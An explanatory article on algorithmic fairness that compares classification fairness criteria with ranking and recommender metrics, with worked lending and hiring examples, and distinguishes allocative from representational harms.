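# Fairness metrics in classification and in recommender systems, and the difference between allocation and representation

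## Fairness in classification, and how a recommender chooses

Fairness metrics are numerical tests of how an automated system treats different people or groups. Most come from research on classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a few categories, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "release" or "detain" for a defendant. A recommender system picks a short ordered list of items from a large catalogue each time a user visits. Music services, news apps, shops, job boards and social networks all use recommenders, and the order of the list affects whose songs people hear and whose applications recruiters open. Researchers have therefore tried to adapt the classification metrics to ranked lists.

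### The classification criteria

Lending is the standard example, but it is usually simplified. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the literature often reduces the lender's options to granting or denying the loan and leaves out interest rates and terms. In the notation used here, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Ŷ = 0 for a refusal, and G is the applicant's group. A hypothetical bank has 100 applicants in group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 in group B, of whom 30 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The example also assumes that someone can list the future repayers in advance. No real lender can, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

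**Demographic parity**, which some authors call statistical parity, requires equal approval rates (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A bank with a perfect predictor lends to two groups of equal size, approving 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. To reach parity with the same 90 loans, the bank would have to approve 45 people in each group, refusing 15 in group A who would have repaid and lending to 15 in group B who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two serious flaws in demographic parity. It can rule out a perfect predictor, and a bank can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The "four-fifths rule" of US anti-discrimination law is looser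 and allows a ratio between the two rates as low as 0.8, but the perfect predictor's ratio of 0.5 fails that too.

There is still a case for parity. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, connect it with the view that the groups are fundamentally alike for the task, so any recorded gap comes from discrimination. Someone who holds that view will distrust the figures 60 and 30, and the perfect predictor too.

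**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only the people who merit approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This quantity is the true positive rate. The perfect predictor approves 60 of 60 repayers in group A and 30 of 30 in group B, so it passes. The bank that approved 45 from each group fails, because it approved 75% of the repayers in group A and 100% of those in group B.

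**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for the people who would default, whose approval rate is the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

A bank with less accurate predictions could meet this criterion by approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, or 56 applicants in group A and 38 in group B. Hardt and colleagues show that a lender can meet it without retraining its model, by applying a separate and sometimes randomised cut-off to each group's scores. The lender then has to use group membership openly in the decision.

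**Calibration** concerns the predicted probability S that lies behind the decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

In each group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay. Otherwise, a loan officer would have reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. *Predictive parity* is a cruder, related criterion for yes-or-no decisions. It requires the share of approved applicants who repay (the positive predictive value, PPV) to be the same in each group.

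**Individual fairness** does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people face similar chances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities with which applicant x receives each outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two applicants are for the task at hand. With only two outcomes, D can simply be the gap between the approval probabilities. If two applicants differ by d = 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. A hard cut-off breaks the rule because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 0% and 100%, so in practice M involves a lottery. Treating everybody alike satisfies the rule trivially, so Dwork and colleagues look for the mapping that costs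 the lender least among those that comply. The result depends on the choice of d. They would like d to be public, either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and they concede that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework.

### Where the criteria conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity: a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they fit together with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no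 classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier misses), and p is the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A "positive" in that data is a reoffender, but the algebra is the same whether a positive prediction is bad for the person, as it is for a defendant, or good, as it is for a loan applicant.

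Suppose the invented bank approves 80% of the repayers in each group, and 80% of its approved applicants in each group repay. Equal opportunity and predictive parity then both hold. The bank approves 48 repayers and 12 defaulters in group A, and 24 repayers and 6 defaulters in group B. Equalized odds fails because the bank approves 12 of the 40 defaulters in group A (30%) but only 6 of the 70 in group B (under 9%).

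The identity also contains its own exception. When PPV is 1, the right-hand side is zero whatever the base rates are. A bank that approves 48 repayers in group A, 24 in group B and no defaulters has equal PPV, equal false positive rates of zero and equal false negative rates of 20%. The conflict therefore needs two conditions: the base rates differ, and the classifier makes at least some false positive predictions. (A bank that lends only to defaulters would escape as well, with a PPV of zero in both groups.)

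Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They combine calibration within groups with two "balance" conditions. One requires the average score of repayers to be the same in both groups, and the other requires the same for defaulters. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available data determine every applicant's outcome with certainty.

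A little arithmetic shows why. Call the repayers' average score u and the defaulters' average score v; balance makes each the same in both groups. Calibration forces a group's overall average score to equal its base rate. So for the invented bank:

0.6 = 0.6u + 0.4v and 0.3 = 0.3u + 0.7v

The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, a perfect score. The bank with no false positives is not an exception this time, because its decisions are not calibrated. Among the people it refused, 12 of 52 in group A (23%) and 6 of 76 in group B (8%) would have repaid, so the probability of repayment after a refusal differs between the groups.

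When base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, though such a score may be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They do not recommend one definition over another, and the mathematics provides no basis for doing so, so a lender has to decide whose errors matter more.

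### One request through a recommender

Suppose a reader opens a news app one morning. The app holds 200,000 articles and the screen has room for ten.

Running a large model over every article would take too long, so big systems commonly work in two stages. The first, *candidate retrieval*, uses a fast method to select perhaps a few hundred articles, and the second ranks them. An article dropped at retrieval cannot be shown to the reader, even if it would have ranked highly. One retrieval method represents the reader and each article as a list of numbers, learned from records of who read what, and keeps the articles whose numbers best match the reader's. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's system as having one model to generate candidates and another to rank them. The design is still in use. In the code that X (2026) published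 for its For You feed, a retrieval model finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, ranks them together with posts from accounts the user follows.

The next stage is *scoring*, in which a more compute-intensive model estimates each candidate's **relevance**, or how well the article meets this reader's need. Relevance is hard to observe, so researchers ask people to judge it or infer it from clicks, purchases and listening. The model has to predict it, often as the probability of a click. These proxies can differ from actual relevance. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a click may be a fair sign of usefulness in web search but a poor one in news, where the headline alone may have told the reader enough. Some models instead learn from pairs of items, adjusting their scores until relevant items tend to rank above irrelevant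 ones. These scores only give an order and should not be read as probabilities.

*Ranking* can be a simple sort by score, but many systems then adjust the order. A well-known method, maximal marginal relevance, fills each slot by weighing an item's score against its similarity to the items already placed above it, so a second report on the same election result may drop below a story on another topic. A system can also draw the order at random from a chosen distribution (**stochastic ranking**), so that articles with nearly equal scores each appear at the top some of the time.

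Then the list appears, and the reader starts at the top and at some point stops. **Position bias** is the tendency of users to look more at items placed higher in a list. To put a number on it, evaluators give each rank a weight, or *discount*, that stands for the chance that somebody looks there. The most familiar is logarithmic:

weight at rank r = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

Rank 1 has a weight of 1, rank 3 a weight of one half and rank 7 a weight of one third. A list's score is the sum of each article's relevance multiplied by the weight of its rank. If only two articles are relevant, the list scores 1.5 when they are at ranks 1 and 3, and 1.13 when they are at ranks 2 and 3.

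The logarithm is a convention, and other curves describe other readers. *Precision at 10* assumes someone equally likely to look at any of the first ten items and certain to look at nothing below. *Rank-biased precision* assumes someone who moves on from each item to the next with a fixed probability, here 0.8. With every curve scaled so that rank 1 counts as 1:

| Rank | Logarithmic | Rank-biased (0.8) | Precision at 10 |
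|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |

The logarithmic and rank-biased curves nearly agree at rank 5 and differ by a factor of more than two at rank 10. The choice of curve matters for fairness because many ranking metrics use *exposure*, which is the sum of these weights over the positions that an item or a group of items receives.

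Last, the app *logs feedback* by recording what the reader opened, skipped or finished. These records help train the next version of the models and change what this reader sees tomorrow. They cover only the articles that appeared on the screen, much as a bank has repayment data only for the loans it made. They also contain position bias, since an article at rank 1 gets some clicks just because it is listed first.

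### Consumers, providers and subjects

Several parties have a stake in that list of ten. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) distinguished the **consumers**, who receive recommendations, from the **providers**, who supply or stand behind the recommended items, and both from the platform that brings them together. Fairness can be a concern for consumers, providers or both. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, every item comes from the same provider, so fairness concerns only the customers. On Kiva, a microfinance site, members supply interest-free money that partner organisations around the world lend to local entrepreneurs. The members are in effect donors, and Burke locates the concern with the partners, whose loan requests compete for the members' money. On a home-rental site, fairness concerns both sides, since minority tenants should see homes like those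 that white tenants see, and minority landlords should get their share of well-qualified tenants.

Ekstrand and colleagues add the **subjects**, the people an item is about. If the news app recommends a report on the closing of a rural hospital, the reader is the consumer, the newspaper is the provider, and the people who relied on the hospital are subjects. They may never have used the app or written anything for it.

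Whether someone is a consumer or a provider depends on the product. Someone looking for work is a consumer when a job board suggests vacancies to them, and a provider when the same site lists their profile for a recruiter. A provider can also be more than one person. A single song can involve the named artist, other musicians, songwriters, a producer and a label, and Ekstrand and colleagues found little data on what any of them would regard as fair.

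## The assumptions of classification metrics that recommendation breaks

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and the other group criteria compare rates between groups. A rate is a good summary of how a system treats a group only if the decisions behind it have about the same value and don't affect one another. A recommender's decisions differ in value and constantly affect one another, so two groups can have equal rates even though the recommender treats one much worse.

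The premise about rates comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who found three assumptions in the usual ways of evaluating predictions. They were writing about measures of predictive performance in general and left open how far such measures bear on fairness. But their examples include the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. Equal opportunity compares the first across groups and predictive parity compares the second, so both fairness metrics rely on the same assumptions.

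### Separately, symmetrically, simultaneously

*Separately* means that an evaluator can judge each decision alone and then add up the results. With yes-or-no decisions, every loan applicant is an approved repayer, an approved defaulter, a refused repayer or a refused defaulter, and the total depends only on how many people are in each group. This works if the decision about one person has no effect on another person's outcome, a condition statisticians call *no interference*. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case that violates it, in which two relatives apply to the same bank and refusing one may leave the other less able to repay.

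*Symmetrically* means everyone counts the same. A wrongly refused loan adds one to the bank's false negatives whether the applicant wanted it for a degree or a holiday, although the refusal probably matters far more to the student.

*Simultaneously* means that the evaluator treats the decisions as a single batch and ignores their order. In predictive policing, for example, if the police use predictions to choose whom to watch, people may change their behaviour in response, and a policy that looked sensible on last year's data can leave society worse off.

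So lending and policing don't fully meet the assumptions either. The assumptions, or at least the "separately" one, are a tolerable approximation for a bank with thousands of mostly unrelated customers, but a recommender violates them by design.

### Five differences

Ekstrand and colleagues start from these three words and list five ways recommenders and search engines differ from the classification setting. The five differences don't correspond neatly to the three assumptions, and one concerns something outside them.

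Items compete for positions. Only one article can be at rank 1, so a decision about one article is also a decision about the others, and the assumption that decisions can be treated separately fails. Competition also affects lower ranks. Maximal marginal relevance spreads similar items out, so journalists who covered the same story as the top article can miss the next few ranks too, however useful their reports would have been by themselves.

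Suppose that 40 articles would suit a reader, 30 from national papers and 10 from local ones, but the screen holds only ten. Even a perfect model can't achieve a true positive rate above 25%. At that rate, equal opportunity requires 7.5 national articles and 2.5 local ones, which no single list can contain. In lending, a perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity. Here it still has to leave out 30 suitable articles, and its predictions don't determine how many of those should be national or local. Each extra slot for a local article also takes one from a national article, whereas a bank with enough money can approve more people in one group without approving fewer in the other.

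Competition also magnifies small errors. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) imagine four equally good gig workers, two in a blue group and two in a red group. A model trained on biased records scores the blue workers 0.92 and 0.91 and the red workers 0.90 and 0.89. If attention is 0.5 at rank 1 and halves at each rank after that, sorting by score gives the blue group 0.75 and the red group about 0.19. A difference of 0.02 in average score becomes a fourfold difference in attention. A bank that approved everyone scoring above 0.8 would approve all four, although a cut-off that fell between their scores would separate them too.

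Recommenders also make decisions repeatedly, so the "simultaneously" assumption fails. A news app may rank the same article thousands of times a day. An article left out of the list in the morning can be at the top that evening because the reader is different, the model has learned more about the article, or the system randomises its rankings. A single list is therefore not enough to judge fairness. If two newspapers take turns at rank 1, their exposure looks unequal in each list but equal over any two consecutive lists, which is why some metrics add up exposure over many rankings.

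Adding up exposure over time reintroduces the symmetry assumption, because it treats an hour of attention today as equal to an hour tomorrow. In another example from Patro and colleagues, two news agencies publish equally good reports of a big event. Agency A's report is ranked first and gets 0.6 of the attention, while agency B's gets 0.4. Then they swap places, so each agency's total exposure is 1.0. But readers' interest in the event has halved by the time they swap. Weighted by interest, A gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and B gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

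Recommendation is also personalized, so its output should depend on who is asking, whereas a credit score shouldn't depend on which loan officer requests it. For example, Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a programmer and a herpetologist who both search for "python" want different things. The system therefore makes a decision about each pair of an item and a user, and the assumption of symmetry fails because some users are worth far more to a provider than others.

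Suppose a hiring site lists equal numbers of men and women and shows each group's profiles 400 times in a week. Men's profiles appear 300 times in searches for senior posts and 100 times in searches for junior ones, while women's appear 100 times in senior searches and 300 times in junior ones. A metric that averages over all searches does not detect this disparity, because the overall rates are equal. Unequal rates, in turn, are not necessarily unfair. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a pianist on a job site whose users mostly hire carpenters and electricians. Showing the pianist's profile as often as a carpenter's would not help the pianist or anyone else.

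The notation of the classification criteria includes a fourth assumption, that the target Y has one value for each person. A bank can eventually find out whether a borrower repays, and the answer is much the same whichever employee handled the application. There is no comparable fact about whether a song is a good recommendation, because listeners disagree.

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) treat relevance as a probability, so a job applicant with a relevance of 0.77 is one whom 77% of the employers making that search would find relevant. Equal opportunity compares people for whom Y = 1, and it is unclear whether this applicant is one of them. The 77% also reflects any prejudices the employers have. In their example, three men have relevance between 0.78 and 0.80 and three women between 0.75 and 0.77. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the difference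 may come from bias among 3% of the employers, but they set the problem aside. If it does, an audit that takes relevance as given will record the employers' prejudice as a difference in merit.

*Relevance* and *merit* are easily confused. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) quotes several papers that define one in terms of the other, and asks whether relevance is an adequate proxy for "worthiness", the quality that fair rankings aim to capture. Classification has a similar problem. Courts' risk tools commonly use a new arrest as a sign of a new crime, although some groups are more likely than others to be arrested for the same conduct. But the analyst can at least say what a better measure would capture, which is whether the person committed a new crime. With songs or news, two users can disagree about whether an item is relevant and both be right, so no single answer is correct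 for everyone.

The last difference is that several classes of people have fairness claims. Audits of lending look at fairness to applicants and rarely at fairness to the bank. A recommender has consumers, providers and subjects, but the classification formulas contain one group variable, G, and don't specify whose group it is. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a hypothetical rental site that steers tenants with poor credit histories towards minority landlords and tenants with better histories towards other landlords. A parity test on landlords would still pass if each group got the same number of enquiries. The "separately" assumption also fails here because each recommendation is an outcome for both a tenant and a landlord. Recommendations can also affect people outside the transaction. A food delivery app's recommendations influence which restaurants get orders, and so which trips its drivers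 get. No rate calculated from the restaurants in the list would reveal that one group of drivers was getting the difficult trips with low tips.

This problem is practical as well as conceptual. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies. One interviewee complained that there was no compelling standard procedure for trading one group's interests against another's. Another needed demographic parity for job seekers in one region and also had to ensure that advertisers in several regions followed different sets of rules. The two aims were compatible, but the engineers had limited time and had to choose which to work on first. Two interviewees said they had thousands of groups to check.

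### A top ten that passes every test

A recruiter searches a site that has 100 profiles, 50 of men and 50 of women. Five men and five women suit the post. The site returns those ten people, with the men at ranks 1 to 5 and the women at ranks 6 to 10. The simplest way to reuse a classification metric is to count a place in the top ten as a positive decision and ignore the order.

| Criterion | Men | Women |
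|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: share of profiles listed | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Equal opportunity: share of suitable people listed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Equalized odds also needs: share of unsuitable people listed | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Predictive parity: share of listed people who are suitable | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

As a classifier the site is perfect, and because the base rates are equal it doesn't even face the conflicts between criteria that troubled the bank. Now give each rank its logarithmic weight:

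men: 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 2.95

women: 0.36 + 0.33 + 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.29 = 1.60

The women receive about 35% of the exposure. The top-ten count does not reflect this because it treats rank 1 and rank 10 as the same favourable decision, even though rank 1 carries about three and a half times the weight.

The women's 35% share depends on the choice of curve. It falls to 25% on the rank-biased curve and is exactly 50% on the flat precision-at-10 curve, which the top-ten count implicitly uses. The flat curve would be right for a recruiter who has promised to interview all ten people, since the men's higher positions would hardly matter, but it poorly describes how most people scroll through a list.

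If the site alternates the two groups, with a man at rank 1, a woman at rank 2 and so on, the women's share rises only to 45%, because each woman is still one place behind a man. Tossing a coin before each search to decide which group goes first would make the expected shares equal. By the top-ten count, all these arrangements are as fair as the original.

### Limited places outside ranking

Employers and universities also have limited places. If competition breaks the classification metrics, it should break them in hiring and admissions, even without a recommender. The contrast between classification and recommendation then seems overstated.

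Selecting people for a limited number of posts breaks, or at least weakens, the assumptions of classification metrics. In *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021) consider 100 qualified applicants, 90 from one group and 10 from another, for three posts. An employer who gives every qualified applicant the same chance satisfies equal opportunity, but a random draw of three will leave out the smaller group about 73% of the time. They propose *equal selection* instead, under which each post is as likely to go to a qualified member of one group as of the other. The two rules agree only if the groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants.

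The example is evidence that equal rates don't determine who fills the posts, but weaker evidence that equal opportunity is the wrong rule. Under equal selection, each of the ten applicants in the smaller group is nine times as likely to get any given post as each of the ninety in the larger group. Someone who wants a varied workforce may accept that, but someone who thinks fairness is about each applicant's chances will not.

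*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows more generally that classifiers that are each fair in isolation can combine into an unfair system. Suppose a company interviews candidates one at a time, gives each a 50% chance of the job, and stops at the first success. Each interview is fair. But the first candidate has a 50% chance of getting the job, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, and people with friends at the company are likely to hear of the vacancy early and so interview sooner. This is effectively position bias, and the chances halve at each step as they do in the example of the four gig workers.

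Dwork and Ilvento's main example is online advertising. Two equally qualified people use a site with a single advertising slot. An employer bids to show a job advertisement to each of them with the same probability, 0.8, which is fair. A seller of household goods, who pays more and wins whenever both bid, bids for the first person with a probability of 0.5 and for the second with a probability of 0.1. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for the first person and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for the second, although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, there are classifiers that are fair alone but unfair in this kind of competition, whatever rule the site uses to break ties. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser at random before looking at the person and run only that advertiser's classifier.

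So the objection is right about the assumption that decisions are made separately. The important distinction is between decisions that draw on a shared, limited supply and decisions that don't, and hiring belongs with recommendation in the first group. This is a concern for anyone who uses equal opportunity to audit a company with three vacancies, even if the company has never ranked applicants.

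The other differences remain. Three identical posts are worth the same to whoever gets them, while ten ranks are worth ten different amounts. A rule designed for scarce places wouldn't fix the problem in the top-ten example, because half of the ten places already go to women. An employer also fills a post once, according to one idea of a good candidate, while the hiring site makes a new list for each recruiter, and each recruiter has a different idea of a good candidate. Because the site makes lists repeatedly, it can rank a candidate sixth today and first tomorrow, an option the employer lacks.

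### Ranking versions of the same criteria

A different reply is that researchers have already adapted the classification criteria to recommendation. In *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) sort these criteria into families and find a counterpart for each. Criteria that use only decisions, such as demographic parity, become comparisons of how often each group's items appear in the list or in good positions. Criteria that also use the true outcome, such as equal opportunity, become comparisons that account for the items' usefulness or for errors in predicted ratings. Calibration also has a counterpart. The survey includes the simple method from the top-ten example, which treats the recommendation list as the positive class and applies any classification criterion to it. Patro and colleagues agree that the classification notions can serve in rankings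 "to a certain extent", and say they typically need adjusting only for the comparative nature of rankings and for how usefulness is modelled.

This is a fair objection to any claim that the criteria are meaningless outside classification. The five differences don't show that equal shares, or reward in line with merit, are the wrong goals for a recommender. Ekstrand and colleagues say only that applying the criteria naively often fails.

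But the translation requires judgment, because the classification formulas don't contain the information it needs. One counterpart to demographic parity that Pitoura and colleagues describe, *top-k parity*, requires members of each group to have the same chance of a place in the first k ranks. The recruiter's list passes at k = 10 but fails at k = 5, where 10% of the men and none of the women are in the first five ranks. Another counterpart compares average exposure, and by that measure the women get 54% of what the men get. All three are reasonable readings of demographic parity, but its formula has no k and no attention curve, so an auditor can't use it to choose between them.

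Some classification metrics keep their name in recommendation but measure something different. In the survey, calibration for recommenders means that a list's mix of genres matches the user's history, so someone who has watched 80% dramas and 20% comedies gets eight dramas and two comedies in a list of ten. A user might want that, but it doesn't test whether predicted probabilities are equally reliable for two groups of providers. Some of the rebuilt metrics also fail to measure what they are meant to. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found exposure measures that always score near-perfect, even when a few items get most of the exposure.

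In interviews by Yan and colleagues, participants found the published metrics hard to adapt, and in a typical project they wrote more than five new ones. This is weak evidence against the metrics themselves, since half of the interviewees struggled to reuse even their own companies' earlier metrics, partly because of poor documentation. One also said they had had little time to read the research. But another said that even with relevant research, the team would still have to work out its own formula because the problem was so specific to the domain.

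## Unequal visibility and unfair portrayal as separate harms

Suppose the hiring site tosses its coin before every search, so that men and women get equal exposure on average. Suppose also that software writes a short summary under each name, and tends to mention the men's qualifications and the women's looks. The women get their share of recruiters' attention, but the summaries stereotype them. The site would score the same on the metrics discussed so far with or without the summaries, because those metrics depend only on each candidate's rank and suitability for the post.

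An unfair share of attention is an **allocative harm**. The stereotyped summary is a **representational harm**.

### Origins of the distinction

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation in *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 paper for SIGCIS, a meeting on the history of computing. That December, Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* put the attendance at nearly 8,000.

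Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes Crawford's definitions of two kinds of harm from her talk. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as when a bank's software repeatedly denies women mortgages. Representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups" because of their members' identity. Crawford's examples included Google Photos, which had labelled black people as "gorillas". She stressed that this kind of harm doesn't depend on anyone losing a resource.

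In the lecture, Crawford also explained why researchers had mostly studied allocation. According to a summary on Packt Hub, a publisher's website, she described allocation as a decision at a particular moment, which makes it easy to count. Representation affects attitudes and beliefs over a long time and is harder to formalise or track. The classification criteria fit that description of allocation closely, since each compares rates of approval or error across a set of decisions.

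Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Barocas and Wallach, draw the distinction more exactly in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. In an allocative harm, people from particular social groups unfairly lose access to important opportunities or resources. In a representational harm, a system's output affects what people understand, believe and feel about a social group, and thereby the group's standing in society. Katzman and colleagues insist that a representational harm affects every member of the group and so is not a harm to specific individuals. Ekstrand and colleagues, who call allocative harms "distributional", use "representational" more loosely and apply it to the misdescription of a single author.

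Recommenders usually allocate exposure, whose value depends on what it leads to. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and divided allocative harm into lost opportunities and lost money. A lack of exposure can cause either, as when recruiters never see a job candidate or a musician's songs get fewer paid plays.

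### Three meanings of "representation"

The word "representation" has at least three meanings in this field, and a complaint that a site "represents deaf people badly" could refer to any of them. On an invented film service, deaf directors made 5% of the films in the catalogue but receive 1% of the exposure. This is poor representation in the sense of a low share of the places, although for the directors it is a matter of allocation. The films the service does recommend might also all show deaf characters as helpless, which is poor representation in the sense of portrayal.

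Machine learning researchers also use "representation" in a technical sense, to mean the list of numbers, or embedding, that a model stores for a user or an item. The film service's model might have learned embeddings that put every film with a deaf character close to the medical documentaries.

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish such a stereotyped encoding from representational harm because it can lead to any kind of harm or to none. A comedy with a deaf lead might never reach people who like comedies, so its director loses an audience. The service might show the comedy in a row headed "Medical stories", which misdescribes it. Or a later ranking stage might use correct genre labels and undo the error before anyone sees a list. A researcher who finds a stereotyped encoding therefore still has to check what reaches users.

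The same paper can use "representation" in both its technical and its moral sense. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) discuss "representational harm" to creators and then look for a "popularity direction" in the model's "representation space". Their method shifts the model's internal numbers along that direction so that its recommendations better match each user's taste for popular or obscure items. This can change which songs a listener hears, but not how a song, its cover or its caption portrays anybody.

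### Cases that separate the two harms

Either harm can occur without the other. Suppose a stock-photo site returns ten pictures for the search "executive", five by women photographers and five by men. The site shuffles the order each time, so each group of photographers gets half of the exposure. But all ten pictures show men, so the page still links executive power with men. Giving the women photographers more exposure wouldn't help if their pictures of executives also show men.

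Now suppose the ten pictures show five women and five men, similarly dressed and in similar offices, but all ten come from one agency. Twenty other agencies offer pictures that suit the search just as well and get no exposure. This problem would be obvious in a count of exposure by agency but would not show up in a check for stereotypes.

In a third example, an online bookshop recommends a novel at rank 3 and refers to its author, a woman, as "he". When she complains, the shop corrects the word and leaves the novel at rank 3. The correction ends a harm but would not change any exposure metric. Ekstrand and colleagues cite the misgendering of authors as a case where the misrepresentation is itself the harm. They also describe a real source of such errors in VIAF, a widely shared file of library data about authors. As of 2020, it did not accurately store multiple or non-binary gender identities,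 so a recommender that relied on it would misdescribe transgender and non-binary authors as a group.

The bookshop case falls into a different category under the stricter definition. Katzman and colleagues treat denying someone the chance to identify themselves as a harm to that individual, which can become a representational harm when it follows a pattern. By that standard, the shop harmed one author, while the gap in the library data harms a group.

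The author is a provider, so representational harm can affect providers as well as subjects. But the distinction between the two explains why the photo site's results differed. The photographer supplies the picture and gains from its exposure, while the person in it may gain nothing. Ekstrand and colleagues give a medical example in which the person who loses out is neither a provider nor a subject. A doctor searches for research on a patient's condition, and the studies at the top of the list had no participants like the patient. The researchers are the providers, the participants are the subjects, and the patient may get worse treatment. In another example, a search engine displayed a row of celebrities as "Famous Cherokee Indians", although most had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. The celebrities probably suffered little. The greater harm was to the Cherokee nation, which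 Ekstrand and colleagues place outside all three roles of consumer, provider and subject.

Repeated rankings can also balance exposure for providers without balancing how subjects are portrayed to each visitor. Suppose the photo site has one page of ten male executives from agency X and another of ten female executives from agency Y, and shows them alternately to 1,000 visitors. Each agency gets half of the exposure, which is enough for the agencies because their sales add up across visitors. Visitors don't combine their impressions in this way, so 500 of them see only men and the other 500 see only women.

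Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that alternating lists might be acceptable for provider fairness but do not necessarily achieve the diverse portrayal that subjects need. They might achieve it for someone who searches every day and sees both lists, but whether that person's impressions average out is a question about psychology. A visitor who searches once sees only one list, and a stochastic ranking can equalise the agencies' exposure while every list remains one-sided.

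### Types of representational harm

Crawford's lecture listed five types of representational harm: stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation and *ex-nomination*. Camera software that wrongly flagged Asian faces as blinking is an example of a failure of recognition. Ex-nomination, a term from cultural theory, means treating a dominant group as the norm that needs no name.

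Katzman and colleagues developed their list for image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to pictures. Their four types are:

- Stereotyping, as when software tags female doctors as nurses. Accurate tags can do it too, if the software tends to tag men with their professions and women with their appearance.
- Demeaning, which suggests that a group deserves less respect. One example is the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes.
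- Erasing, as when software doesn't apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs.
- Reifying, which treats a social group as natural and fixed. Software that sorts faces into male and female assumes that there are only two genders and that both are visible.

Shelby and colleagues found 14 kinds of representational harm in the literature and reduced them to six types, adding alienation and the denial of self-identification. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, returns to four types.

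| Type of harm | Crawford's lecture | Katzman and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demeaning | Yes, as "denigration" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erasing | Partly, as "recognition" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reifying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alienating | No | Within erasing | Yes | No |
| Denying self-identification | No | As a harm to individuals | Yes | Within reifying |
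| Under-representation | Yes | No | Within stereotyping and erasing | Within erasing |

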